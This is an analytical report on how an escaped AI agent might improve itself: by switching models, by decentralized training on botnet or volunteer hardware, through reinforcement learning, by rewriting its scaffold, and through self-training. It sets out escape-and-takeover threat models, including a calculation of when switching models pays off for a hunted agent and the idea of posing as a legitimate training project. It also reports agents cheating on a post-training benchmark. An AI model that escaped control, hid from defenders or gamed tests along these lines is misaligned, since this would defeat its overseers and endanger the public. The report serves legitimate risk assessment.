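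Salib considers an AI that trains its successor. Downloading a successor is riskier in one respect, because a company trained the model for its own purposes and the agent had no influence on the model's goals. But the agent can try the model on small jobs first and keep the old weights. That protects the agent from a model whose goals obviously differ from its own, but not from one that behaves well only during the trial.

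The benefit of switching to a new model also depends on where the agent's goals are. If they are mostly written in its prompt and memory files, the new model reads the same instructions and may continue the work. If they come from the old model's training, the agent loses them when it switches models. The new model might also refuse some of the work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't presented as malicious. According to AISI, anyone who has a model's weights can often easily remove its training to refuse such requests.

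One reply to Salib is that an AI can become much more effective without changing its goals, by getting faster hardware or better tools, or by making more copies of itself. He accepts that some improvements carry less risk but expects them to bring smaller gains. He thinks even copying isn't entirely safe, because an exact copy is a competitor if the agent's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the metal that it personally bends.

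Critics have also pointed out that an AI in danger of deletion might reasonably gamble on switching to a new model. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next year with its old model and a 60 per cent chance with a new one, and that the new model has a 40 per cent chance of sharing its goals. Switching raises the chance that an active agent will still be pursuing those goals from 10 to 24 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of surviving with its old model should keep it. Salib's argument is therefore weaker when defenders are hunting the agent or newer models are driving it out of paid work. He also grants that an AI might "accept replacement gladly" if the successor were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

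The argument assumes an agent that plans around its own goals, and current models may not do this consistently. The GPT and Claude agents that installed Qwen in Palisade's tests were following instructions and had nothing to lose, so they are weak evidence about what an escaped agent would do. But people have been improving AI quickly despite the same risk, and an AI might be no more careful.

In a large population, the copies wouldn't all have to agree to switch. If one in a thousand switched to a new model that earned more or broke into more machines, its descendants could eventually outnumber the rest. Salib argues that AIs could cooperate to prevent this kind of race, but escaped agents that hide in separate cells would find it hard to monitor one another. Switching could also shut an agent down, because a new model with no inclination to keep itself running might read the old agent's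 notes and stop paying for the server.

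## Could it train a better model on scattered computers?

An escaped agent that only downloads other people's models will stay behind the people who train them. To get ahead, it would have to do some training itself, probably on machines scattered across homes, offices and rented servers. Scattered machines can run a model, though slowly, as with Anthropic's television boxes. Training one is much harder, but companies and volunteers have trained models of up to 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet.

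### What training demands of a machine

For each batch of text in pretraining, a chip calculates how a small change to each weight would have improved the model's predictions. The resulting list, with one number per weight, is called the gradient. When many chips share the work, each reads different text, so they have to average their gradients before changing the weights. Otherwise, their copies of the model would become different. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre do this several times a second. Copies that are only answering questions don't need to exchange anything.

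Training also takes more memory than running a model. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per weight: four for the weight itself, four for its gradient, and eight for two running averages of past gradients. The program that adjusts the weights, called the optimiser, uses these averages to decide how far to move each one. A model with 26 billion weights can run in 13 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight but needs 416 gigabytes to train. At 4 gigabytes per television box, that is at least 104 boxes instead of fifteen.

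Machines also drop out. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which four of twelve servers disappeared at once, and the team chose to restart from a saved copy of the model. If television boxes dropped out at the slower of the two Mirai clean-up rates, a chain of 104 would lose one about every two and a half hours. Its replacement would have to download 3 gigabytes of weights and running averages, which takes 20 minutes at 20 megabits a second. The chain could therefore recover, but only if another machine had kept a copy of what the lost box held.

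### Exchanging updates less often

The slow connections between computers are a bigger problem. For a model with 26 billion weights, each exchange of updates is 52 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second needs 5.8 hours to send that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, took about 235,000 exchanges to train. At 5.8 hours per exchange, the uploads alone for that many exchanges would take 155 years.

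Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to make most of these exchanges unnecessary. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a procedure that repeats five steps:

1. Every worker, meaning a machine or a cluster of machines, starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the text for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
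3. Each worker calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The workers average these movements.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends out the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and after 500 steps one worker has moved it to 0.52 and another to 0.56. The average movement is 0.04, so without momentum the shared weight becomes 0.54. The workers have shared their changes to this weight once instead of 500 times.

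In Douillard and colleagues' main test, eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for eight workers that used the same data and computing but exchanged updates at every step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9 per cent worse. But the largest model they trained had 400 million weights, a tiny fraction of a modern model's size.

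Later projects also shrank each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the updates into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take at full precision. The worker saves whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's updates, so small but persistent changes get through eventually.

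For the model with 26 billion weights, 235,000 training steps would need these uploads at 20 megabits a second:

| Method | Exchanges | Time per upload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 2 bytes per update | 235,000 | 5.8 hours | 155 years |
| Every 500 steps, 2 bytes per update | 470 | 5.8 hours | 113 days |
| Every 30 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 7,833 | 4.7 minutes | 26 days |

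Each worker would also have to download updates from the other nineteen. At 100 megabits a second, that would add about 18 minutes per exchange, or 98 days in total. These delays are still substantial, but they are no longer absurdly long.

### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth needed for training but not the memory, because every worker holds the whole model. A worker training 26 billion weights in the usual way needs 416 gigabytes of memory, and few people with a 20-megabit-per-second upload connection own a machine with that much.

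The alternative is to give each machine only a few layers, as Anthropic did with its television boxes. But in training, the machines must pass corrections back along the chain as well as results forward. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin works through an example with 7.5 billion weights in 32 layers. The results for one long passage come to 67 megabytes per layer. At 100 megabits a second, sending them takes about 5 seconds for one layer and nearly three minutes for all 32. Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, restricted the form of these results so that they take up a hundredth of the space, which cuts each transfer to about a twentieth of a second.

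### The largest runs so far

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. The last column below is based on this figure.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Machines and participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s, from 30 approved contributors | 6 × 10²² |
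| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Node-0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | over 1,700 consumer graphics cards, from 303 volunteers | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 17 participants at a time, with eight or more B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s that the developer rented | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

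All five runs relied on willing participants or on machines the developer had paid for. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B ran on data-centre chips, and only Node-0 depended on consumer graphics cards. Nobody has pretrained a model of useful quality on hijacked household devices, or on anything as weak as a television box.

The AI company Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 in 42 days on servers in North America, Europe and Asia. Each server trained for 38 minutes between exchanges of updates with the others, and a worldwide exchange typically took about eight minutes. The model scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's older LLaMA models, trained in a data centre on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 per cent with 7 billion weights and 46.9 per cent with 13 billion. Scattering the work did little obvious damage at this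 scale, though all these scores are poor by current standards.

Consilience ran on Psyche, a training network built by Nous Research. In an earlier test, Nous had cut the data sent in one exchange from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*. But when Lidin and colleagues tested a Consilience checkpoint, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as proof that training over the internet works at this size. Nous then moved on to smaller experiments and post-training a 36-billion-weight model that ByteDance had pretrained.

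Covenant-72B has by far the best results. Anyone could join its training without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a data-centre model from 2023 trained on nearly twice as many tokens. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the two models learned from different data and developers have become better at choosing data since 2023. But K2, a data-centre model with 65 billion weights and somewhat more training, scored about the same. Covenant-72B is good evidence that scattered computers can train a competent model, though one nearly three years behind the frontier.

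Its participants were not much like home users. According to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, eight B200s, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip than the H100, rent for about $50 an hour. The participants' connections may also have been fast. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, with uploads of at most 110 megabits a second. But their compression figures imply that one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, about twice the reported time. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip rather than each participant, which would make each participant's connection eight times as fast.

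Node-0, Pluralis' public run, is a better guide to ordinary hardware. It ran for more than three weeks, although many participants had connections slower than 100 megabits a second. Machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only 10 per cent of their peers. Even so, the model's error fell about as fast as in a comparable data-centre run. But the whole run took only 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, which two H100s could have done in roughly the same time. Participants came and went, so the number of cards running at once may have been far below 1,700. A home-hardware run that began in June 2026 is even smaller, with 3 billion weights and a target of 50 billion tokens, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*.

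Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B but was trained for only two days, to test the technology. Cruz, whose company built it, reports that it trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of equivalent machines in one data centre. At its average of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed almost four years to train on 1.1 trillion tokens, as Covenant-72B did. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B, but a plan is little evidence of whether such a run would succeed.

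Covenant-72B needed a validator to test incoming updates, because strangers might submit worthless ones to collect the reward. Copies of an escaped agent, running on machines it controls, would have less reason to cheat one another, although a defender who captured a machine could send harmful updates.

However, the projects used services that an agent might lose. Covenant-72B's participants stored their updates with Cloudflare, a large internet company, which could close the accounts of an agent it had identified. Node-0 used software that lets machines exchange data directly, but an agent would have to keep that software working while people tried to take its machines away.

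### How much computing could it gather?

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s at 38 to 43 per cent of their maximum speed. At 40 per cent, one H100 does about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so 40 do about 5 × 10²³ and 10,000 do about 1.3 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The same training would take 10,000 H100s about four years and 40 H100s about a thousand years.

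By this calculation, a fleet the size of the Kimwolf botnet, which Anthropic equates to 40 H100s, could train one Covenant-72B a year. This far overstates how much training the botnet's television boxes could do, because Anthropic's figure compares how fast the machines generate text. An H100 generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it does far more arithmetic per second in training. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion of its weights for each token, which takes roughly 8 billion operations. The fleet's 52,000 tokens a second therefore come to about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a rate that a single H100 can reach in training.

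When a chain works on one reply, each box is idle most of the time while the other fourteen take their turns. Training could use the boxes more fully by sending many passages through in succession. But training takes 104 boxes per copy of the model, so two million boxes would form about 19,000 chains, which would all have to average their updates over home connections.

Averaging over that many workers wastes computing. Epoch AI cites later tests of DiLoCo in which going from one worker to eight reduced quality as much as cutting computing by a third. If the same loss recurs with every eightfold increase, 10,000 workers need about six times as much computing as one data centre to reach the same quality. So even if the boxes matched 40 H100s, a year's work would be equivalent to about 8 × 10²² operations in one data centre, a little more than INTELLECT-1 used.

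Renting 10,000 real H100s at $1 an hour each would cost $240,000 a day, which is more than any known agent has earned but within reach of a large criminal business. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, so the agent would need about one in 1,600. But most of those chips belong to companies that would notice if someone else used them for a year.

### Could scattered training catch up with the frontier?

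Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. It found that the computing used in the largest training runs on scattered computers had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The largest scattered runs of 2025 still used only about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up in about five and a half years.

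Epoch AI looked at two large networks of scattered machines to judge how long such growth could last. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and spending that much on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded that today's training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

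The twentyfold rate may already be out of date. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024 with 6 × 10²² operations, and Lidin and colleagues announced Covenant-72B in March 2026 with 4.8 × 10²³. That is eightfold growth in under sixteen months, or about fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate scattered training would only keep pace with the frontier and the thousandfold gap would remain.

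Some developers think Epoch AI's view is too cautious. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains. Cruz thinks that splitting the model over many single chips could make training cheaper than it is in data centres. He points out that sixteen A100s, enough to hold Orion-100B, rent for $20 an hour, while a participant in Covenant-72B needed hardware that rents for $50 an hour.

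That makes joining cheaper, but not the training itself. At Nvidia's listed speeds, eight B200s do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic as sixteen A100s for 2.5 times the price. Older chips would have to become much cheaper, or sit idle in large numbers, before they were the more economical choice. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the idea.

The techniques may also help the laboratories. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers training over the internet from large companies spreading one run over several of their own sites, and both benefit from exchanging less data. Google DeepMind (2026) described in April a version of DiLoCo that trains over internet-speed links and combines different generations of chips in one run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a run spread over a dozen sites that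 together draw 10 gigawatts. For comparison, xAI planned at the time to expand its Colossus data centre in Memphis to 1.5 gigawatts. An escaped agent could copy the published methods, but a laboratory using them would still have far more chips.

Epoch AI's ceilings also fit an escaped agent poorly. Folding@home's volunteers wanted to help medical research, and Bitcoin miners buy equipment to make money. An agent could offer payment too, perhaps while posing as an ordinary training project, and its contributors might never learn whose model they were training. But it would then compete with real projects for the same chips, and would have to publish its model or pay contributors enough that they didn't ask to see it.

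Pretraining is mostly a waste of effort for an agent with a few dozen chips. A year of training on 40 H100s would produce something like Covenant-72B, but Kimi K2.5, which took about twelve times as much computing to train, is free to download. Pretraining makes sense only if developers stop releasing good open models or the agent has thousands of chips.

### Improving a model that already exists

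Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, costs much less than pretraining. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3 per cent as many as they used to pretrain it. Sixteen H100s in two ordinary servers could do this in about twelve days, for roughly $4,500 at $1 per GPU-hour. An agent that could rent two servers next to each other wouldn't need to spread the work across scattered computers.

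Fine-tuning and other post-training can produce large gains. They raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score from 37.5 to 49.9, and its score on school maths problems from 8 to 39 per cent. Part of that improvement came from using Llama 3.1 405B, a much stronger model, as a teacher, so the result doesn't show how much INTELLECT-1 could have learned without it.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so the machines that do it don't have to exchange gradients. They only download the latest weights from time to time and send back text.

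*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, in this way. In every round, contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 maths or programming problems. A central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted then adjusted the model's weights and sent them back to the contributors. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster, and some of the work could run on consumer graphics cards. In earlier tests on a smaller model, training on answers from a version up to four steps out of date did not slow learning, so machines could keep working while new weights were being sent.

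Connection speed still matters, though. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes at about 590 megabits a second. At 20 megabits a second it would take almost seven hours, while the central cluster took only about 22 minutes per round in the shorter of the two main experiments. Quantising the weights to 4 bits would cut the download to less than two hours, but the machine would still be several rounds behind. Television boxes would also be slow to write each long answer, at 0.39 tokens a second. The method works better for an agent with a few hundred decent graphics cards on good connections, plus one server to do the training.

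Over two weeks the model's success on the training problems rose significantly, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B. They had to choose the problems carefully, because a smaller model had barely learned from a set with many problems that were too easy or too hard for it. Having useful problems to train on therefore matters at least as much for an escaped agent as how many machines it has. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a single central cluster. This suggests that a company free to choose still finds centralized training easier.

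Training the same model repeatedly may also become harder. QwQ-32B was less stable in training than another model built on the same pretrained weights, and Jaghouar and colleagues suspect this was because QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning. In their preliminary tests, the model's performance eventually collapsed in every run. They could delay the collapse but not rule it out. An agent that retrained itself this way would need to keep old versions of its weights and test each new version before switching to it.

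## Could it improve by learning from its own work?

Retraining is the most expensive way for an agent to learn from experience. An agent can also improve without changing its weights, by writing down what it has learned or rewriting its scaffold. Neither needs training hardware, so even an agent on one rented server could do both.

### Keeping notes

An agent that has worked out how to do a job can save the steps as notes, and its scaffold can add them to the prompt next time. Developers call such a saved procedure a skill. The notes take up almost no storage, and one copy of the agent can send them to all the others. In Anthropic's tests, notes like these made later copies of a small model much better at one set-up task.

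Notes mostly help a model find the right approach to a task, which it must then carry out. Suppose a model finds the right approach 30 per cent of the time and, when it does, carries it out correctly 80 per cent of the time. It succeeds in 24 per cent of attempts. A perfect note about the approach would raise this to 80 per cent, and the remaining failures would be mistakes in carrying it out. More detailed notes might prevent some of those mistakes, but a model with thousands of notes also has to pick out the few that apply.

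*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) supports the idea that the limit lies in the model that uses the advice. The study compared seven models on three sets of tasks, and measured separately how well each model wrote updates to a harness (another name for a scaffold, including its memory) and how much it gained from using them. Strong and weak models wrote almost equally useful updates, never more than 3.1 percentage points apart. Results varied much more with the model that used the updates. A modestly capable escaped agent could therefore probably keep decent notes, but might not gain much from them.

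### Rewriting the scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can edit its own. The best-known experiment is by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

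1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

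The system doesn't always pick the best agent as the parent. If an agent solves a share a of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. This helps the system escape dead ends, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a better change possible later.

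After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python software, up from 20 per cent. Polyglot, the other test, consists of exercises in several programming languages. The model was the same at the end of each run as at the start. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
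| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full method | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The agent gained 30 points on SWE-bench. It didn't need to get better at improving itself to gain 19 of them, because the starting agent could achieve that much by editing its successors, though those gains tapered off quickly. The other 11 points are evidence that an agent that gets better at programming also makes better changes to its own code.

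Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. But the experimenters supplied a lot of help. They wrote the rules for choosing parents, which the agents couldn't edit, and showed o1 the hidden tests for tasks the agents had failed. An escaped agent would have no such tests for most real work.

It could also download a free scaffold instead of developing its own. OpenHands, a free scaffold written by people, solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model, which is about what the DGM run achieved. That run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, enough to rent a GPU at $1 an hour for two and a half years.

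Changing the model can also matter more than changing the scaffold. On the full Polyglot test, the DGM raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6 per cent with the simple starting scaffold and 36.8 per cent with the improved one. But on SWE-bench, the improved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 per cent, so a good scaffold can be worth keeping when the agent changes models.

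### What the newer experiments add

In the DGM, people had designed the procedure for deciding what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. The new system improved about as much at programming as the DGM had, and it also worked in other fields. Its agents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, scoring 71 per cent on new papers, against 63 per cent for an existing system designed by people. They initially scored zero, but only because their answers were in the wrong format.

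The agents also built themselves a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked. When moved to a new task, marking answers to mathematics competitions, these improved agents produced much better successors, while the original agent had achieved almost nothing in 50 rounds. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can get better at improving itself in general. But the model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to show improvement that speeds itself up.

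Gains have been much smaller when the agent starts with a strong model. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four models a 49-line scaffold. Each model worked through 60 tasks, read the records and marks, rewrote the scaffold, and repeated this five times. On tasks they had not seen before, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 each gained about 5 points, which put both level with the scaffolds professional engineers built for Codex and Claude Code. A smaller GLM model gained less than 2 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna got worse.

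Xu's study is a preprint by one independent researcher, but he ran the GPT-5.6 Sol experiment three times and got average scores of 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2. This suggests that the process was approaching a similar level each time. Perhaps strong models need less help from a scaffold. If so, an escaped agent will gain less from rewriting its scaffold as its model improves.

Other reported gains look more dramatic. *Self-Harness* (2026) found improvements for three models on all three of its tests, by up to 132 per cent in relative terms, but it began with a minimal scaffold, from which large relative gains are easier. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before making a change. It developed a scaffold with a Qwen model and then gave it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9 per cent on Polyglot, though that score reflects the model's ability as well as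 the scaffold's quality.

Some of the improvement also comes from using more computing. A new scaffold may succeed more often only because it makes three attempts at each task instead of one, which takes three times the computing. An escaped agent with a fixed number of chips would then finish each job more reliably but take on only a third as many. The DGM's best agents made several attempts and chose between them, and they cost more to run than the starting agent.

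*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that in many settings, a large share of the gain came from either extra computing or overfitting, which means getting better at the particular test tasks but not in general. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that fixing failed tasks doesn't guarantee continued success on the others. An agent therefore has to repeat its old tests after each change, so every round takes more computing.

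### Training on its own answers

A fixed model limits how much notes and scaffolds can help, and changing its weights could raise that limit. An agent produces plenty of text it could train on, but training on all of it gains nothing on average, because this would be distillation with the model as its own teacher, and its probabilities already match the teacher's exactly.

In practice it would get worse, because any sample of its output leaves things out. Suppose a fact appears in 1 per cent of the model's answers, and the model trains a successor on 100 of them. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor may then never mention it, and later generations can't recover it from their own output. Common material gradually replaces rare material, a decline researchers call model collapse.

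The usual reply is that model collapse happens only if each generation's output replaces the original data. If the human-written text stays in the training mix, every generation can still learn the rare facts in it. An escaped agent could easily keep such text in the mix, because it can download large collections for free. Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect the agent to decline. But keeping the old data only prevents a loss, and the agent still needs new information to improve.

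The model could learn from agreement among its own answers by answering each question several times, treating the most common answer as correct and training on that. If it answers a yes-or-no question five times, the majority will be right 68 per cent of the time when each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only 32 per cent of the time when each has a 40 per cent chance. Training on the majority would therefore make the model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. It would stop improving once it gave the same answer to a question every time.

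An outside check, such as running a program, avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this kind of check to let a model set its own exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output, so nobody needs to write an answer key. For example, a program might reverse a list and double each number, turning 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find a missing input, or reconstruct the program from examples.

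*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to looking things up. One copy of a model uses a search engine to write questions, and another learns to answer them. As the second copy improves, easy questions earn the first less reward, so training pushes it toward harder ones. People write no training questions or answers, but the search engine still supplies information from outside the model.

A model trained with "zero data" still needs an environment that can correct it and exercises that it can sometimes solve. Even then, more rounds of training don't guarantee more progress. In Prime Intellect's preliminary runs, its reasoning model's performance collapsed despite reliable checks.

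### Can agents train other models?

An agent that understood how to train models could choose the data, find out why a run had failed and try another method, rather than just repeat a fixed recipe. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a small pretrained model, one H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models.

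Agents have improved since then. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores below, which are from a later version of the test. The researchers ran most of the agents themselves, on a less powerful GPU than the one used for the official results, but took Claude Opus 4.8's score from those results.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
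|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after training for this work | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |
| The models' developers | 51.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, achieved about two-thirds as much improvement as the developers had, partly by distilling a larger model in 10 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer on one of the small models, scoring 36.5 against the developer's 44.8, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026).

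An escaped agent's model has already had professional post-training. Judging by these scores, if the agent redid that work from the pretrained weights, it would probably end up with a worse model than it started with. Its prospects are better if it adds one narrow skill to its existing weights. Agents have already beaten developers at training models for narrow tasks. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent at calling software functions, more than the official version scored.

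Gao and colleagues also showed that a fairly small model can learn to do post-training. They automatically turned research papers into 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models attempting them, and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 324 of the best sessions. Its score more than doubled. An escaped agent could benefit directly, because the researchers have published their code and data.

Which sessions they kept made a large difference. On a shorter version of the test, the trained model scored 26 when they kept every session that had produced a better model, 31 when they kept only those in which the agent had worked sensibly, and 53 when they applied both filters. So checking only the result is not always enough, because an agent can succeed with a bad method that later fails elsewhere.

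Even then, the trained model made no progress on AIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. The stronger models had rarely succeeded at tasks of that kind, so it had few good sessions to learn from. Gao and colleagues also say they have not yet had the model train an improved successor to itself. It has trained only models with about 2 to 4 billion weights, far fewer than its own 35 billion.

Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions or submitting the developer's finished model. An escaped agent that trained on its own test questions would get a misleading score and might therefore adopt a worse model. But it would be sensible for the agent to use the developer's finished model.

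### Can agents do open-ended research?

Post-training a model for a known test is a well-defined job, but researchers also have to decide what to investigate, what would count as evidence, and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could make these decisions, using the questions from two unpublished papers. One asked how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how a model that works with tables of data can detect that new data differ from what it was given before.

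Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 in credits for its own running costs, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of its papers received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas also resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

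More resources might not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent. Automatic reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of changing their methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

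Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, bias alone doesn't easily explain the low marks, given the small data sets and unspent budgets. People also helped the agents by fixing a bug in the scaffold, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing.

Anthropic's own figures are more impressive. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A company might also define "leads" more generously than an outsider would.

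The two findings can both be right. A laboratory's work includes a lot of programming, testing and adjusting towards a known target, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of the progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from steadily raising measurable scores, an escaped agent may be able to improve without writing a paper that an expert would accept.

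### Working without a laboratory

An agent that can do this work in a laboratory may still lack what it needs elsewhere, though some reliable tests are easy to find. Coding benchmarks are free to download, and hacking attempts are easy to score because the agent either gains access or doesn't. The agent could also install common software on its own machine and practise breaking into it without alerting anyone. Hacking is therefore one of the skills it could most plausibly improve. Staying hidden is much harder to practise, because a copy that fails may be destroyed before it can learn from the attempt.

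Testing also takes a lot of computing. If an agent succeeds about half the time, it needs to run each of two versions of itself on roughly 800 tasks to tell a 5-point improvement from luck. In the DGM experiment, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so 800 would cost about $4,700 per version. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, and using cheaper models would reduce the price. An agent that tested too little would often keep changes that did nothing or made it worse.

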